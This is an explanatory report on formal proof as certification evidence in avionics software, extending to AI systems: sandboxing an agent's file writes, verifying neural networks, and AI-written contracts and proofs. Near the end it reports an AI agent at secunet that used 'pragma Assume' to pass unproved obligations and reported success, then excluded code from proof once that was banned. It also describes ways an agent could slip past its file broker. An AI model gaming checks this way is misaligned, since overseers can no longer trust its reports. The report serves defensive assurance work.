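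Engineers also have to decide how large an error is acceptable, which depends on how the program uses the result. An error of a trillionth of a degree makes no difference to the position of a control surface. But if the program compares the result with a threshold, even a tiny error can send it down the wrong branch.

### Assumptions that end in human judgement

Tinelli lists nine things that users of an ordinary model checker have to trust, including its algorithms, its code, the libraries it uses and the compiler that built it. Proof certificates reduce the list to five, since users no longer have to trust the model checker's own code. Both lists include the assumption that the model and the properties accurately describe the real system, which no proof tool can confirm by itself.

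The same is true at Airbus, where tools can establish a large part of most assumptions but people have to judge the rest:

| Assumption | What a tool can establish | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The method is sound | A machine-checked proof, for parts of some tools | Whether the published argument is correct and applies to this use |
| Pointers are valid and separate | Astrée checks the whole program | Whether Astrée has the right description of the compiler and computer |
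| Inputs stay within their ranges | Astrée can confirm that the program rejects other values | Whether the ranges and units match the real sensors |
| Floating-point numbers behave like real numbers | Fluctuat bounds the error | How much error is acceptable |
| Hardware registers behave as the contract assumes | Nothing, beyond what tests on the hardware reveal | Whether the designer has understood the data sheet |
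| The formula expresses the prose requirement | Nothing | Whether the two have the same meaning |

Tests can expose some mistakes in these judgements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1053 Use of Supplements Clarifications* (2020) quotes the principles behind DO-333 from DO-248C, the standard's supporting document. Those principles justify always testing as a way to check compatibility with the hardware and to confirm that engineers have understood how the source code relates to the object code. A test on the real computer might reveal a misread data sheet, but it is less likely to reveal an input range that is wrong only for a tank size that nobody has installed yet.

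### What happens in an audit?

The applicant presents its case in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, before it does most of the work. Pothon explains that the plan states which tools need qualification, at which level and for what credit. DO-333 changes what the plan must contain, and a correction in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1033 Missing references in DO-333/ED-216 Annex FM.A Table FM.A-10* (2022) directs applicants to the relevant section. Early agreement matters a great deal for unit proof, because if an auditor rejected the method near the end of a project, the team would have to write unit tests for functions it had already proved.

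Cofer outlines the evidence an applicant might present. The applicant would name the tool and the objectives it was used for, then explain why the tool is acceptable and why, for example, 1,000 tests are sufficient. The test results would come only at the end, "almost incidentally". Much of an audit is therefore about the reasons for trusting the evidence.

The FAA's AC 20-115D and EASA's AMC 20-115D recognise DO-330 and DO-333 by name, so an applicant no longer has to present proof as an alternative method. But neither authority appears to have published an account of how its staff judge a soundness argument or decide that a list of assumptions is complete.

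Practitioners expect close scrutiny of formal methods. The Forum for Aeronautical Software wrote its 2020 paper for drone developers who worried that the supplements would be a burden. The Forum cites replacing testing with formal analysis as an example of a process that requires "significant rationalization and proof", and notes that developers can choose to avoid it. It advises them to select an approach and then work out the details with the authority.

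How much justification an applicant needs also seems to depend on the auditor, as Pothon and Ochem warn in their guide. The difficulty of explaining Check-It to certification experts and the forum's failure to agree on dissimilar tools both support this. However, these are all remarks by practitioners, and nobody seems to have compared how different auditors judge the same proof.

Public accounts of real audits come from applicants, toolmakers and their research partners. They describe how authorities accepted unit proof on the A380 and CompCert on the ATR computer. Companies have little reason to publicize a proof that an auditor refused, so these accounts show that authorities grant credit, but not how often they refuse it or why.

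The rules for tools may change before the rules for proofs. In 2015, Cofer raised the possibility of adapting DO-330 for formal methods tools within DO-333, or of issuing a new edition of DO-330. EUROCAE now plans a new edition of DO-330 for 2029.

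## What have other companies and NASA found, and how widely is the credit used?

Other aerospace companies have applied the same kinds of analysis to flight software. In their published accounts, they mostly use it to find errors or strengthen a manual check, and much less often to drop work the standard requires.

### NASA's worked examples

NASA's Langley Research Center expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 gives, and in 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. The main result, Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* (2014), presents three examples, one each for theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. All three concern a dual-channel flight guidance system, which has two copies of the equipment that calculates steering commands.

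The examples focus on evidence that could satisfy the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. A real applicant would also have to meet the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance. Cofer and Miller state that the material does not represent a complete certification effort. Applicants and auditors can use it as a pattern to discuss, but nobody was seeking approval for an aircraft, so it can't show whether an authority would accept the evidence.

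Using three methods on one system fits what Rockwell Collins had already learned. In *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, written shortly before DO-333 appeared, Miller advises matching the method to the problem. Model checkers work well on logic with only true-or-false values, short lists of named values and small integers, and engineers can learn to use them in a couple of days. Floating-point arithmetic needs more powerful solvers that are harder to use, and some problems still need a theorem prover. In a flight guidance system, a model checker suits the logic that chooses between climbing and holding altitude, but probably not the code that calculates steering commands.

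### Model checking at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins engineers drew many of their designs in Simulink, a graphical language for control systems, and generated code from them. The company and the University of Minnesota built a program that translates such designs into the input languages of several model checkers. The translation had to be automatic because some designs changed every day, and a handwritten model would soon have been out of date.

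Miller reports four trials on avionics designs:

| Design | Size | Properties checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode logic of a flight control system for business and regional jets | 36 modes, 488 transitions | Not given | 26, of which the model checker found 17 |
| Window manager for cockpit displays | 16,117 Simulink blocks | 563 | 98 |
| Redundancy management for an unmanned aircraft | 169 blocks, repeated for each of ten control surfaces | 62 | 12 |
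| Actuator commands for a similar unmanned aircraft | More than 2,000 blocks | Not given | 5 |

The window manager controls which cockpit panel shows which data, and after a failure it sends the most critical information to a suitable panel. Its largest component can reach up to 1.5 × 10^37 states. The model checker can handle that many because it uses logical formulas to describe huge sets of states at once. Visiting them one by one, at a billion a second, would take about 5 × 10^20 years. By the end of the project, the designers were writing their own properties and checking them after every design change.

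All these errors were in designs still under development, so the counts do not show how many would have reached an aircraft. Of the 17 errors the model checker found in the mode logic, the engineers judged that reviews and tests could have missed 13 and would have been unlikely to find another one. They presumably expected reviews and tests to find the remaining three.

Only the redundancy management trial compared model checking with testing. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored two separate teams, which worked from the same requirements for a Lockheed Martin aircraft. The model-checking team found 12 errors, and the testers found none.

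That result is less one-sided than it looks. Lockheed Martin rated six of the 12 errors as too minor to affect flight safety. Two others led to changes in the requirements, one was a duplicate, and three concerned requirements that the programmers had not yet implemented. The testers also did not run a comprehensive test program. According to Miller, they spent almost 50% more time than the model-checking team, but according to another account of the trial, they spent only about half as much. The trial is good evidence that model checking finds rare combinations of failures that testers miss, but weak evidence about which method takes less time.

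None of these results depended on certification credit. Seeking credit would have raised harder questions in the trials, because credit depends on the cases where the tool finds nothing.

The actuator trial would have failed DO-333's soundness condition. The model checker could not handle floating-point numbers, so the team multiplied them by a scaling factor and converted them to integers. With a factor of 100, for example, 0.004 becomes 0, and the checker could miss an error that occurs only above 0.003. The team could confirm each reported error by simulating the original design, but if the checker reported no errors, that did not prove the original design was free of them.

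For the other three trials, an applicant would have had to define the notation. Simulink had no published formal semantics, so in practice the translation program determined what each diagram meant. The applicant would have had to justify that meaning, show that the generated code matched it, and qualify the translator or check its output.

### How quickly does proof become cheaper?

Rockwell Collins also measured how much work theorem proving takes for a beginner. In 1993 and 1994, it worked with the research institute SRI International to prove the correctness of parts of the microcode in the AAMP5, an avionics processor. Microcode is the built-in program that carries out each instruction. They completed proofs for 11 instructions, at an average of 308 hours of project time each. On a second design, the AAMP-FV, they completed proofs for 57 instructions at about 38 hours each. Miller concludes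 that a tenfold fall in cost is realistic once a company has the skills and supporting libraries.

Experience accounts for only part of the fall. The AAMP-FV had 80 instructions instead of 209, a simpler structure, and a design intended to make verification easier. The hours also show that proof itself was not the largest expense on the AAMP5:

| Work | AAMP5 | AAMP-FV |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing formal descriptions of the processor | 2,274 hours | 268 hours |
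| Proofs | About 800 hours for 11 instructions | Not given separately |
| Management and training | 316 hours | Not given separately |
| Average per proved instruction | 308 hours | About 38 hours |

The AAMP5 proofs took about 73 hours per instruction. Even if all 38 hours per instruction on the AAMP-FV were proof work, the proofs took about half as long. The formal descriptions took much less time to write, partly because the processor's designers now wrote them, so no outside expert had to learn the design first.

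These projects concerned microcode, and nobody manufactured the AAMP-FV. Still, a company that tries proof on one small product may greatly overestimate the cost of its next project.

### Dassault Aviation's robustness analysis

Dassault Aviation began experimenting with formal analysis of its Falcon flight control software in 2004. It wanted to show that abnormal inputs, such as readings from a broken sensor, could not make the software misbehave. According to Moy and Ledinot, the software units averaged about 50,000 lines of C, which a code generator produced from a graphical model.

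The few hundred assertions in the model typically limit the values passed to library functions. For example, a function that looks up a value in a table might work only for speeds from 0 to 500. If another part of the program passed it 600, the assertion would be false and the result might be meaningless.

Dassault's integration tests included pilots and real hardware, but the company found it costly and inconclusive to design tests that might violate an internal assertion. Engineers instead argued by hand that no external input could violate one. This was feasible because the company's design rules, enforced by a custom tool, made ranges easier to follow.

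In the experiment, engineers gave Frama-C input ranges wide enough to include abnormal readings. Its abstract interpretation component followed these ranges through the program and proved about 85% of the assertions. It also checked for run-time errors and allowed for floating-point rounding. Frama-C's WP plug-in, the tool used for Airbus's unit proofs, handled the remaining assertions with automatic provers.

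An invented example shows why an engineer might need both:

```c
if (low > high) low = high;
width = high - low;
```

Suppose `low` and `high` each lie between 0 and 100, and a library function requires `width` to be at least 0. An analysis that tracks only ranges can't prove the assertion, because it puts `width` between −100 and 100. WP proves it by working backwards. If the first line changes `low`, then `width` is `high - high`, or 0. Otherwise, `low` is no greater than `high`, so `width` is still at least 0.

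The analysis required an expert to add a few assertions about the results of library functions with heavy numerical calculations, which took knowledge of both the model and abstract interpretation. Setting up the analysis took about one person-month. The control engineers who verify the model could then rerun the analysis themselves until an algorithm changed substantially.

The manual argument had also taken about a person-month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. Dassault therefore gained nothing on the first release. On each later release, it saved roughly a person-month, minus the time for reruns and corrections. The saving is believable, but it is modest for a flight control program.

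The experiment can't show whether proof is cheaper than testing, because Dassault had never verified these assertions by testing. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge this, although the article introduces the work as a replacement for robustness tests and calls formal verification cost-effective at both Dassault and Airbus. The Dassault evidence supports the narrower claim that automatic analysis can strengthen a manual argument and make it cheaper to repeat.

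### SPARK and the objectives it could satisfy

Lockheed Martin used SPARK from 1997 for control software on the C-130J military transport, and BAE Systems later used it to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance. Lockheed Martin's use began 14 years before DO-333 was published, so it shows that SPARK can be used for real avionics but not that an authority has given its proofs credit under the supplement.

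Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, sets out how an applicant could earn that credit. Moy was the SPARK product manager at AdaCore, the company that sells the tools. The objectives are:

| Table in DO-333 | Objectives | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FM.A-4, design | 2, 4 and 5: accuracy and consistency, verifiability, and conformance to standards of low-level requirements | Requirements written as contracts |
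| FM.A-5, source code | 1 to 6, including compliance with low-level requirements and absence of run-time errors | SPARK's language rules and automatic proof |
| FM.A-6, executable | 3 and 4: compliance and robustness with low-level requirements | Source code proof plus property preservation |
| FM.A-7, replacements for structural coverage | 5 to 8 | Proof combined with reviews |

Some of these claims are overstated. Moy says that contracts guarantee consistency because contracts on different functions can't conflict. They can't conflict in the sense that each contract constrains only its own function, but two functions can still interpret the same value differently, as in the earlier wheel sensor example.

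The proposal for property preservation is more original. The team runs its integration tests with every contract compiled into a check. If a compiler error made the limiter return 31 where its contract requires 30, the check would fail when a test made that call. The team then repeats the tests without the checks and compares the outputs to confirm that compiling the contracts hasn't changed how the rest of the code behaves.

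Checking the contracts during integration tests adds little work, since the team has to run those tests anyway, but it is weaker than the proof it supports. It covers only the calls that the tests make. The same compiler also translates the contracts, so it could introduce the same error into a calculation and its check, and the check would pass despite a wrong value. Moy claims only a very high probability that the tests would reveal a compiler error.

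In 2017, Moy saw no reasonable way to show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. CompCert's qualification in 2026 addresses this problem better for C, but CompCert does not compile Ada.

AdaCore discussed its process with the FAA and EASA to help future applicants. Pothon and Ochem wrote in 2025 that authorities had already accepted most of the technologies in their guide on actual projects. The guide also covers compilers, test generators and coverage tools, so this statement does not establish that an authority has let an applicant replace tests with SPARK proofs. The guide names no certified project that did so.

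### How many projects have used DO-333?

In February 2017, five years after the supplement appeared, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. The statement is credible because AdaCore would have benefited from naming one. Some projects may still have used the supplement without saying so, since companies do not usually publish the certification plans that name the supplements they use. Miller observes that industry has less need than researchers to publicise its use of formal methods.

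The best-known successes do not contradict Moy. Airbus earned certification credit for its A380 unit proofs as an alternative method under DO-178B, and DO-333 describes these proofs as an example. Dassault was still experimenting with formal methods.

Two developments since 2017 are Airbus's mandatory proof process and the credit for CompCert on the ATR computer. Both involve Airbus, so they show that one large manufacturer and its partners use proof routinely. They cannot be used to estimate how many other applicants claim the credit in 2026.

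Security certification shows that an authority can examine a proof in great depth when the product is small and important enough. In 2005, another Rockwell Collins processor, the AAMP7G, received a certificate to handle unclassified and top-secret data at the same time. The certificate rested largely on a proof that data in one partition could not affect another partition without permission. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency compared the formal model with every line of trusted microcode, and the certifiers then reran the proof on their own copy of the theorem prover.

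### Why companies have been slow to claim credit

The existing process already produces safe code, at least when the requirements are right. Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a fatality to software that failed to implement its requirements. They add that errors in fielded systems tend to lie in the requirements, which a proof of the code doesn't check. A company therefore has to justify switching to formal methods mainly by the savings. These could be large, as Moy and Ledinot cite an estimate that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development.

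Miller thinks most researchers greatly underestimate how hard it is for a company to change tools. Once hundreds of engineers have learned a process and a certification authority has accepted it, the company changes it only for a compelling reason. He recommends building formal tools around the languages engineers already use, as Rockwell Collins did with Simulink. Airbus instead created new languages and a 12-day course, an investment a smaller supplier may not be able to afford.

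A company also has to keep its test benches. If it spends €6 million on integration tests and benches and €4 million on unit tests, replacing the unit tests with proofs could save at most €4 million. The proofs also require training, contracts, evidence about the compiler and replacements for structural coverage, so a first project could easily cost more than before.

The main reply is that proof becomes cheaper after the first release, because tools can rerun it. Dassault's figures support this for one type of analysis. The argument is weaker for equipment that rarely changes, and a large redesign can force engineers to rewrite contracts and loop invariants as well as code.

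Formal methods tools have rarely been qualified, as NASA noted when it commissioned its own trials. Moy considered the lack of agreement on how to apply DO-333 a major obstacle, despite the drafting committee's efforts to explain it. Vendors can help with both problems by supplying qualification evidence and discussing a standard process with the authorities in advance. Moy reported that authorities were looking favourably on applicants who did this.

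Rockwell Collins used formal methods to find design errors before the expensive integration stage, and Miller expects the savings to repay the cost of the analysis many times over. A company can get this benefit without changing its official tests, as Airbus did for years with Astrée, so early error detection is a good reason to use formal methods but a poor reason to claim credit for them.

Better automated provers need less expert help, which directly reduces the cost of replacing tests. Automation matters less for numerical software. Miller described floating-point arithmetic as an unsolved problem and trigonometric functions, which navigation software uses constantly, as even harder. Airbus and Dassault later handled some floating-point code with abstract interpretation, but each company tailored its analysis to its own programs.

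Most of the evidence on cost comes from people with an interest in the answer. Moy and Ledinot's article had authors from AdaCore, Dassault, Airbus, the research laboratory Onera and the software company TrustMySoft, and Miller assessed his own employer's work. They were also best placed to know the figures, and they disclosed several that weaken their case, such as Dassault's lack of gain on a single release. The Air Force trial came closest to a fair comparison because it used separate teams, but the model-checking team used tools that its own company had helped build.

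## What carries over to AI systems?

Much of an AI system is ordinary software that runs the model, limits what it can access and checks its outputs before anything acts on them. Engineers can write requirements for this software as they would for a flight computer, so DO-333's rules apply to it almost unchanged. They are a poor fit for the learned model itself, because nobody chose its weights to meet particular requirements. AI has also started to write code, contracts and proofs, which could remove much of the cost that has kept most companies from replacing tests with proofs.

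### Software around a model

The limiter from earlier sections works the same way whether a formula or a neural network supplies the command. If a network outputs 55, the control surface gets 30. The proof covers every possible command, so the engineers don't need to know why the network produced 55. But if the network outputs 12 when the correct command is −12, the limiter passes the 12 on.

A proof about access control takes more work. Consider an AI agent that writes reports, with the system requirement that it never saves files outside the directory `/work`. The agent can't write to the disk directly. It sends a file name and the contents to a small program, here called the broker, which writes the file.

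An engineer might first have the broker accept any path that starts with `/work/`, and a prover would easily show that the code does this. But `..` means "go up one directory", so `/work/../etc/passwd` starts with `/work/` and leads to the system's list of users. The formula is weaker than the prose requirement, and only a reviewer who compares the two, or a test with such a path, would reveal the mistake.

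A safer design accepts only plain names, without slashes or dots:

```c
bool plain_name(const char *s) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < 64 && letter_or_digit(s[i])) i++;
    return i > 0 && i < 64 && s[i] == '\0';
}
```

The contract says that the function returns true exactly when `s` holds between 1 and 63 letters or digits and then ends. The loop invariant is that every character before position `i` is a letter or a digit. The broker then runs two lines:

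```c
if (!plain_name(name)) return REFUSED;
file = openat(work, name, O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_EXCL, 0600);
```

Here `work` is a handle to the permitted directory, which the broker opened when it started. With these options, the operating system creates a new file, or fails if the name is already in use. This also rules out links, which are entries in one directory that lead to a file in another.

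Under DO-333, the proof of `plain_name` could replace its unit tests, but the team would also have to do the work that replaces structural coverage. The contract's two cases, accept and refuse, cover every input and don't overlap. A data-flow check would confirm that the function changes nothing, and a reviewer would look for extraneous code.

Most of the remaining work concerns the assumptions:

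| Assumption | How the team could justify it |
|---|---|
| `s` points to readable memory | Static analysis of every call |
| `name` does not change between the two lines | The broker first copies it into private memory |
| `work` refers to `/work` | Review and test of the start-up code |
| The operating system creates the file only in that directory | Documentation and tests, or a proof about the system |
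| The agent has no other way to write | Review and test of the system's settings |
| The binary behaves as the source code does | A verified compiler, or analysis of the object code |

The second assumption fails if the agent and the broker share the memory that holds `name`, because the agent could then replace `report` with `../keys` after the check. Airbus's contracts count register reads to prevent a similar error.

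Integration tests would still have to run on the real operating system and file system. Testers would put a link called `report` in `/work` and confirm that the broker refuses to follow it. They would also try to write to the disk directly from the agent's process.

An AI agent can search for a case an engineer forgot by trying thousands of names and every other route to the disk, which a broken sensor doesn't do. Proof is therefore more valuable here than for sensor readings, since it covers all the names. Each unproved assumption is also more dangerous, because the agent might find a case where it fails.

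A team could strengthen the fourth assumption by proving the operating system's kernel correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents verifying xv6, a small teaching kernel, in the Rocq proof assistant. A kernel proof would not help if an administrator gave the agent's process permission to write to the whole disk.

The code that runs a neural network can be proved in the same way. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. A contract can state that formula, and a prover can show that the code follows it and never reads outside an array. The proof holds for any weights, including those of a badly trained network.

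Outside aviation, there is usually no authority that could grant a developer credit under DO-333, but the developer could still model its own safety argument on the standard's rules.

### The learned model itself

Unit proof needs a low-level requirement for the code to meet, but a network that detects runways in camera images has none. Its high-level requirement might be to report a runway whenever one is visible, but nobody knows how to write a formula about pixels that is true of runways and false of motorways, which is why the project needs a network. EASA (2026) gives the same reason in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, saying that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by refining requirements step by step.

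DO-333 requires a proved function's requirements to specify an output for every input condition. AI developers provide labelled examples instead, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible values. A contract built from a million labelled images would specify the right answer only for those images, so proving it would establish no more than running a million tests.

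Traceability fails as well. In the reverser function, `&& pulled` traces to the lever requirement, but a weight of 0.37 in a network contributes to the answer for nearly every image and traces to no particular requirement. A network might have learned to miss the runway whenever a yellow truck is in view. In ordinary code, that behavior would probably need a branch that no requirement explains, and structural coverage or a review could expose it. In a network, the same few loops run for every image, so a handful of tests can execute every statement without revealing the behavior.

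The last thing missing is a precondition, a formal statement of which inputs the proof covers. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls for the applicant to define an operational design domain, which lists the model's intended operating conditions and their ranges. For a camera, these could include brightness, contrast and vibration blur. But a prover can't use a brightness range to determine which pixel arrays are realistic photographs of an airfield. According to the paper, some conditions, such as the weather or the time of year, need a definition in words, and experts should review whether the list is complete.

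Much of the assurance then has to come from the data. The applicant states how accurate, relevant and representative the data must be, and keeps separate sets for training, validation and testing. EASA also expects this process to produce requirements that may not trace to higher-level ones. The applicant has to validate these requirements and send them to the safety assessment, as engineers did with the lever threshold of 50.

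#### What a proof about a network can show

Formal methods can still establish particular properties. EASA and Collins Aerospace, which Rockwell Collins became part of, studied this in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. They used a network that helps maintenance crews on the ground by estimating how much longer a bearing in airborne equipment will last. According to EASA, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and whether it behaves as intended, all of which correspond to objectives in the concept paper.

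An invented miniature shows how this works. Suppose a trained network predicts the remaining life in hours from a vibration reading *v* between 0 and 10:

*L(v)* = 500 − 60 · max(0, *v* − 2) + 80 · max(0, *v* − 6)

Engineers expect that more vibration never means a longer life. Up to *v* = 6, the last term is zero and the middle term can only lower the prediction, so the property holds. Above 6, the network's prediction rises by 20 hours for each unit of vibration, from 260 hours at 6 to 280 at 7. Perhaps the training data contained few readings that high.

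A formal analysis would find this counterexample even if no test used those values. The team could retrain the network, or limit its design domain to readings up to 6 and add ordinary software that rejects higher readings. The team could also prove stability, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. For readings from 0 to 6, a change of 0.1 shifts the prediction by at most 6 hours.

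None of this shows that the 260-hour prediction is correct. A network that always predicted 260 hours would be stable, and its prediction would never rise with vibration. The properties are useful evidence, but they are not a complete set of requirements, so they could not replace functional tests the way Airbus's contracts do.

Size is another obstacle. Each `max` in the formula creates two cases, so a network with 1,000 of them can have up to 2^1000 cases, or about 10^301. Over-approximation avoids checking every case but can cause false alarms. In its summary of ForMuLA, EASA lists scalability as a challenge and asks for more research on models with many inputs, which would include image-processing models.

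#### The state of the guidance in late 2026

No finished aviation standard yet settles what credit a proof about a learned model can earn. EASA has guidance, a proposed regulation and a share in an industry standard, all at different stages:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Published for comment on 3 June 2026 |
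| EASA's proposed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) | Published in November 2025, not yet adopted |
| ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. EASA took comments on it until 12 August, and comments on the proposed specifications closed in March. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

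ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to cover how companies develop and certify aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the end of December, with the supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027. EUROCAE's public summaries of the draft do not mention formal proof.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that even where EASA has set objectives, no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. An applicant with a stability proof would therefore have to negotiate certification credit for it with the authority, much as Airbus did for unit proof under DO-178B.

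#### Two views from certification practice

Some researchers want AI developers to prove that a system stays within a safety specification before deploying it. Few people who argue for or against this seem to draw on avionics. The closest equivalent is a discussion among specialists about how to certify learned components.

In its 2019 slides, Collins Aerospace repeats the argument that formal methods find defects early, and adds that machines should take over tedious reviews and tests that people do badly. In a 2023 presentation on ForMuLA, the company proposes formal methods as a means of compliance for key objectives. It compares a neural network's response near the edge of its design domain with DO-178C's robustness tests. Proof is useful here because tests can only sample such inputs.

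The bodies that write the rules give reasons for caution. SAE International and EUROCAE see a gap in the current certification approach, which relies on engineers turning their knowledge into requirements and models. EASA adds, in its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training. On this view, a proof about the finished weights leaves out much of what an authority needs to know, including whether the training data represented real flights. The truck example supports this, since nobody would think to prove that yellow trucks make no difference.

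The two views conflict only if somebody treats a few proved properties as a full specification. Collins does not do this, but anyone who proposed to prove that an AI system is safe in general would have to, unless they could write down what "safe" means for every input.

### When AI writes the contracts and proofs

EASA's 2026 paper applies to AI the usual rule that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An untrusted model could therefore write a proof, as long as a trusted checker examined every step. Collins Aerospace is interested in this approach. Its May 2026 slides describe generative AI that writes contracts and annotated code and then starts the verification itself.

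#### How often the proofs succeed

Early results with language models were modest. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) had a model add annotations to existing SPARK programs, which completed all the open proofs for 50.7% of the benchmark. In *CASP* (2025), language models repaired 177 (19.9%) of 888 C files whose ACSL annotations had failed verification. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026), annotations from conventional tools still had higher proof rates than those from three language models.

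Systems that give the model the prover's feedback and let it try again do much better. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns an AI agent to each function of a C program. The agents write contracts and loop invariants, and Frama-C/WP, which Airbus also uses, checks them. Each agent assumes contracts for the functions that its own function calls, instead of waiting for those functions to be finished, and negotiates with their agents if the assumptions turn out wrong.

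On 15 real-world benchmarks, the provers established 99.9% of the goals about run-time errors and 94.5% of those about the contracts and loops. The best earlier systems reached 89.8% and 84.7%, respectively. The largest benchmark was a 20,000-line parser for X.509 certificates, which computers use to identify each other. VERDICT proved all of its run-time error goals and 90.6% of the others in under six hours, while the original verification took experts months. An applicant would still have to deal with the remaining 9.4% of those other goals, because other proofs may depend on them.

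*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports an even larger effort at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote encryption and communication software in SPARK, directed by a person who wrote no code or proofs. The prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, of which 5,039 concerned a component that a person had written. For one encryption scheme, six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of work by a junior developer. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative, but it suggests a far larger saving than Airbus claimed for unit proof.

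#### Wrong contracts

A high proof rate is poor evidence that the contracts are good, because weak contracts are easier to prove. In the file broker, an AI might write a contract for `plain_name` that requires only the first character to be a letter or digit. Code that accepted `a/../../etc/passwd` would then satisfy that contract.

Two errors remained in the secunet software after the proofs were complete. One was in an encoder the agent wrote for an encryption scheme with several parameter sets, which was correct only for the smallest set. The prover had checked the encoder only for run-time errors, and published test values for the larger sets revealed the mistake.

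The other error was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. The standard derives each key from four pieces of data in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the middle two. The two sides still appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed when the program talked to OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

DO-333 would not have let an applicant drop the functional tests in either case. The proofs could have earned credit for the absence of run-time errors, but no contract specified what the encoder or the key derivation had to compute, so the requirements were incomplete. If the agent had written a contract with the same two fields swapped, the completeness check would also have passed. Then only a reviewer comparing the contract with the standard, or the test against OpenSSH, could have caught the error.

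#### Wrong assumptions

An AI can also complete a proof by assuming too much. *VERDICT* shows how assumptions pass from a function to its callers. In its example, one function reverses an array by calling another to swap pairs of elements. The swap needs both positions to be valid memory. The reversing function can't guarantee this by itself, so its agent adds a precondition that the whole array is valid, which every caller must then establish.

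This is how contracts should work, but the program's entry point has no caller left to prove its preconditions. Lin and colleagues state that the proved goals hold if the preconditions of the entry functions do. For a certificate parser, it is reasonable to require the surrounding program to supply a valid buffer, but requiring the certificate to be shorter than 1,000 bytes would be an assumption about data that an attacker may have written.

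When an agent at secunet couldn't prove some obligations, it used `pragma Assume`, which makes the SPARK prover accept a fact without proof, and reported success. A person noticed, and after Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof altogether. Excluding code couldn't be banned outright, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK.

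Software can list such gaps automatically. In the xv6 project, a program continuously rechecks the proofs and reports every axiom the main theorem depends on. That theorem covers the whole kernel, so the proof also fails if agents have written conflicting specifications for different parts. Someone still has to judge whether each axiom is true of the real hardware.

#### What the applicant still has to check

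| What the AI writes | Does the proof checker catch an error? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loop invariant | Yes | Nothing |
| Proof steps | Yes | Nothing |
| Code | Only where it violates the contract | Review for extraneous code, and integration tests |
| Contract | No | Comparison with the requirement |
| Assumption | No | Evidence from another analysis, a review or a test |
| Tests | No | Independent expected results |

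When an AI writes the code, there needs to be stronger evidence that the checker is correct. A person writing proofs will run into a prover bug only by accident, but an AI that keeps changing its code until the prover accepts it may end up exploiting one, even if no one intended it. In *VERDICT*, each agent had up to 24 rounds, and the checks relied on three large solvers. This risk strengthens the case for a small proof checker such as Check-It from NASA's trials.

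The contracts also depend on requirements that an AI can understand. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) examined software for Scania trucks and found that the written specifications relied on unstated assumptions about how Scania writes code. The researchers resolved the resulting ambiguities by looking at an existing implementation, which an AI agent may not have.

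Reading code could become the largest part of the work. DO-333 requires a review or a non-formal analysis to find extraneous code, however the code was written. The secunet collection has 77,700 lines. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one person would need about 19 weeks to read it once. Some of the code is duplicated because the agent copied the logic of one encryption scheme for each parameter set.
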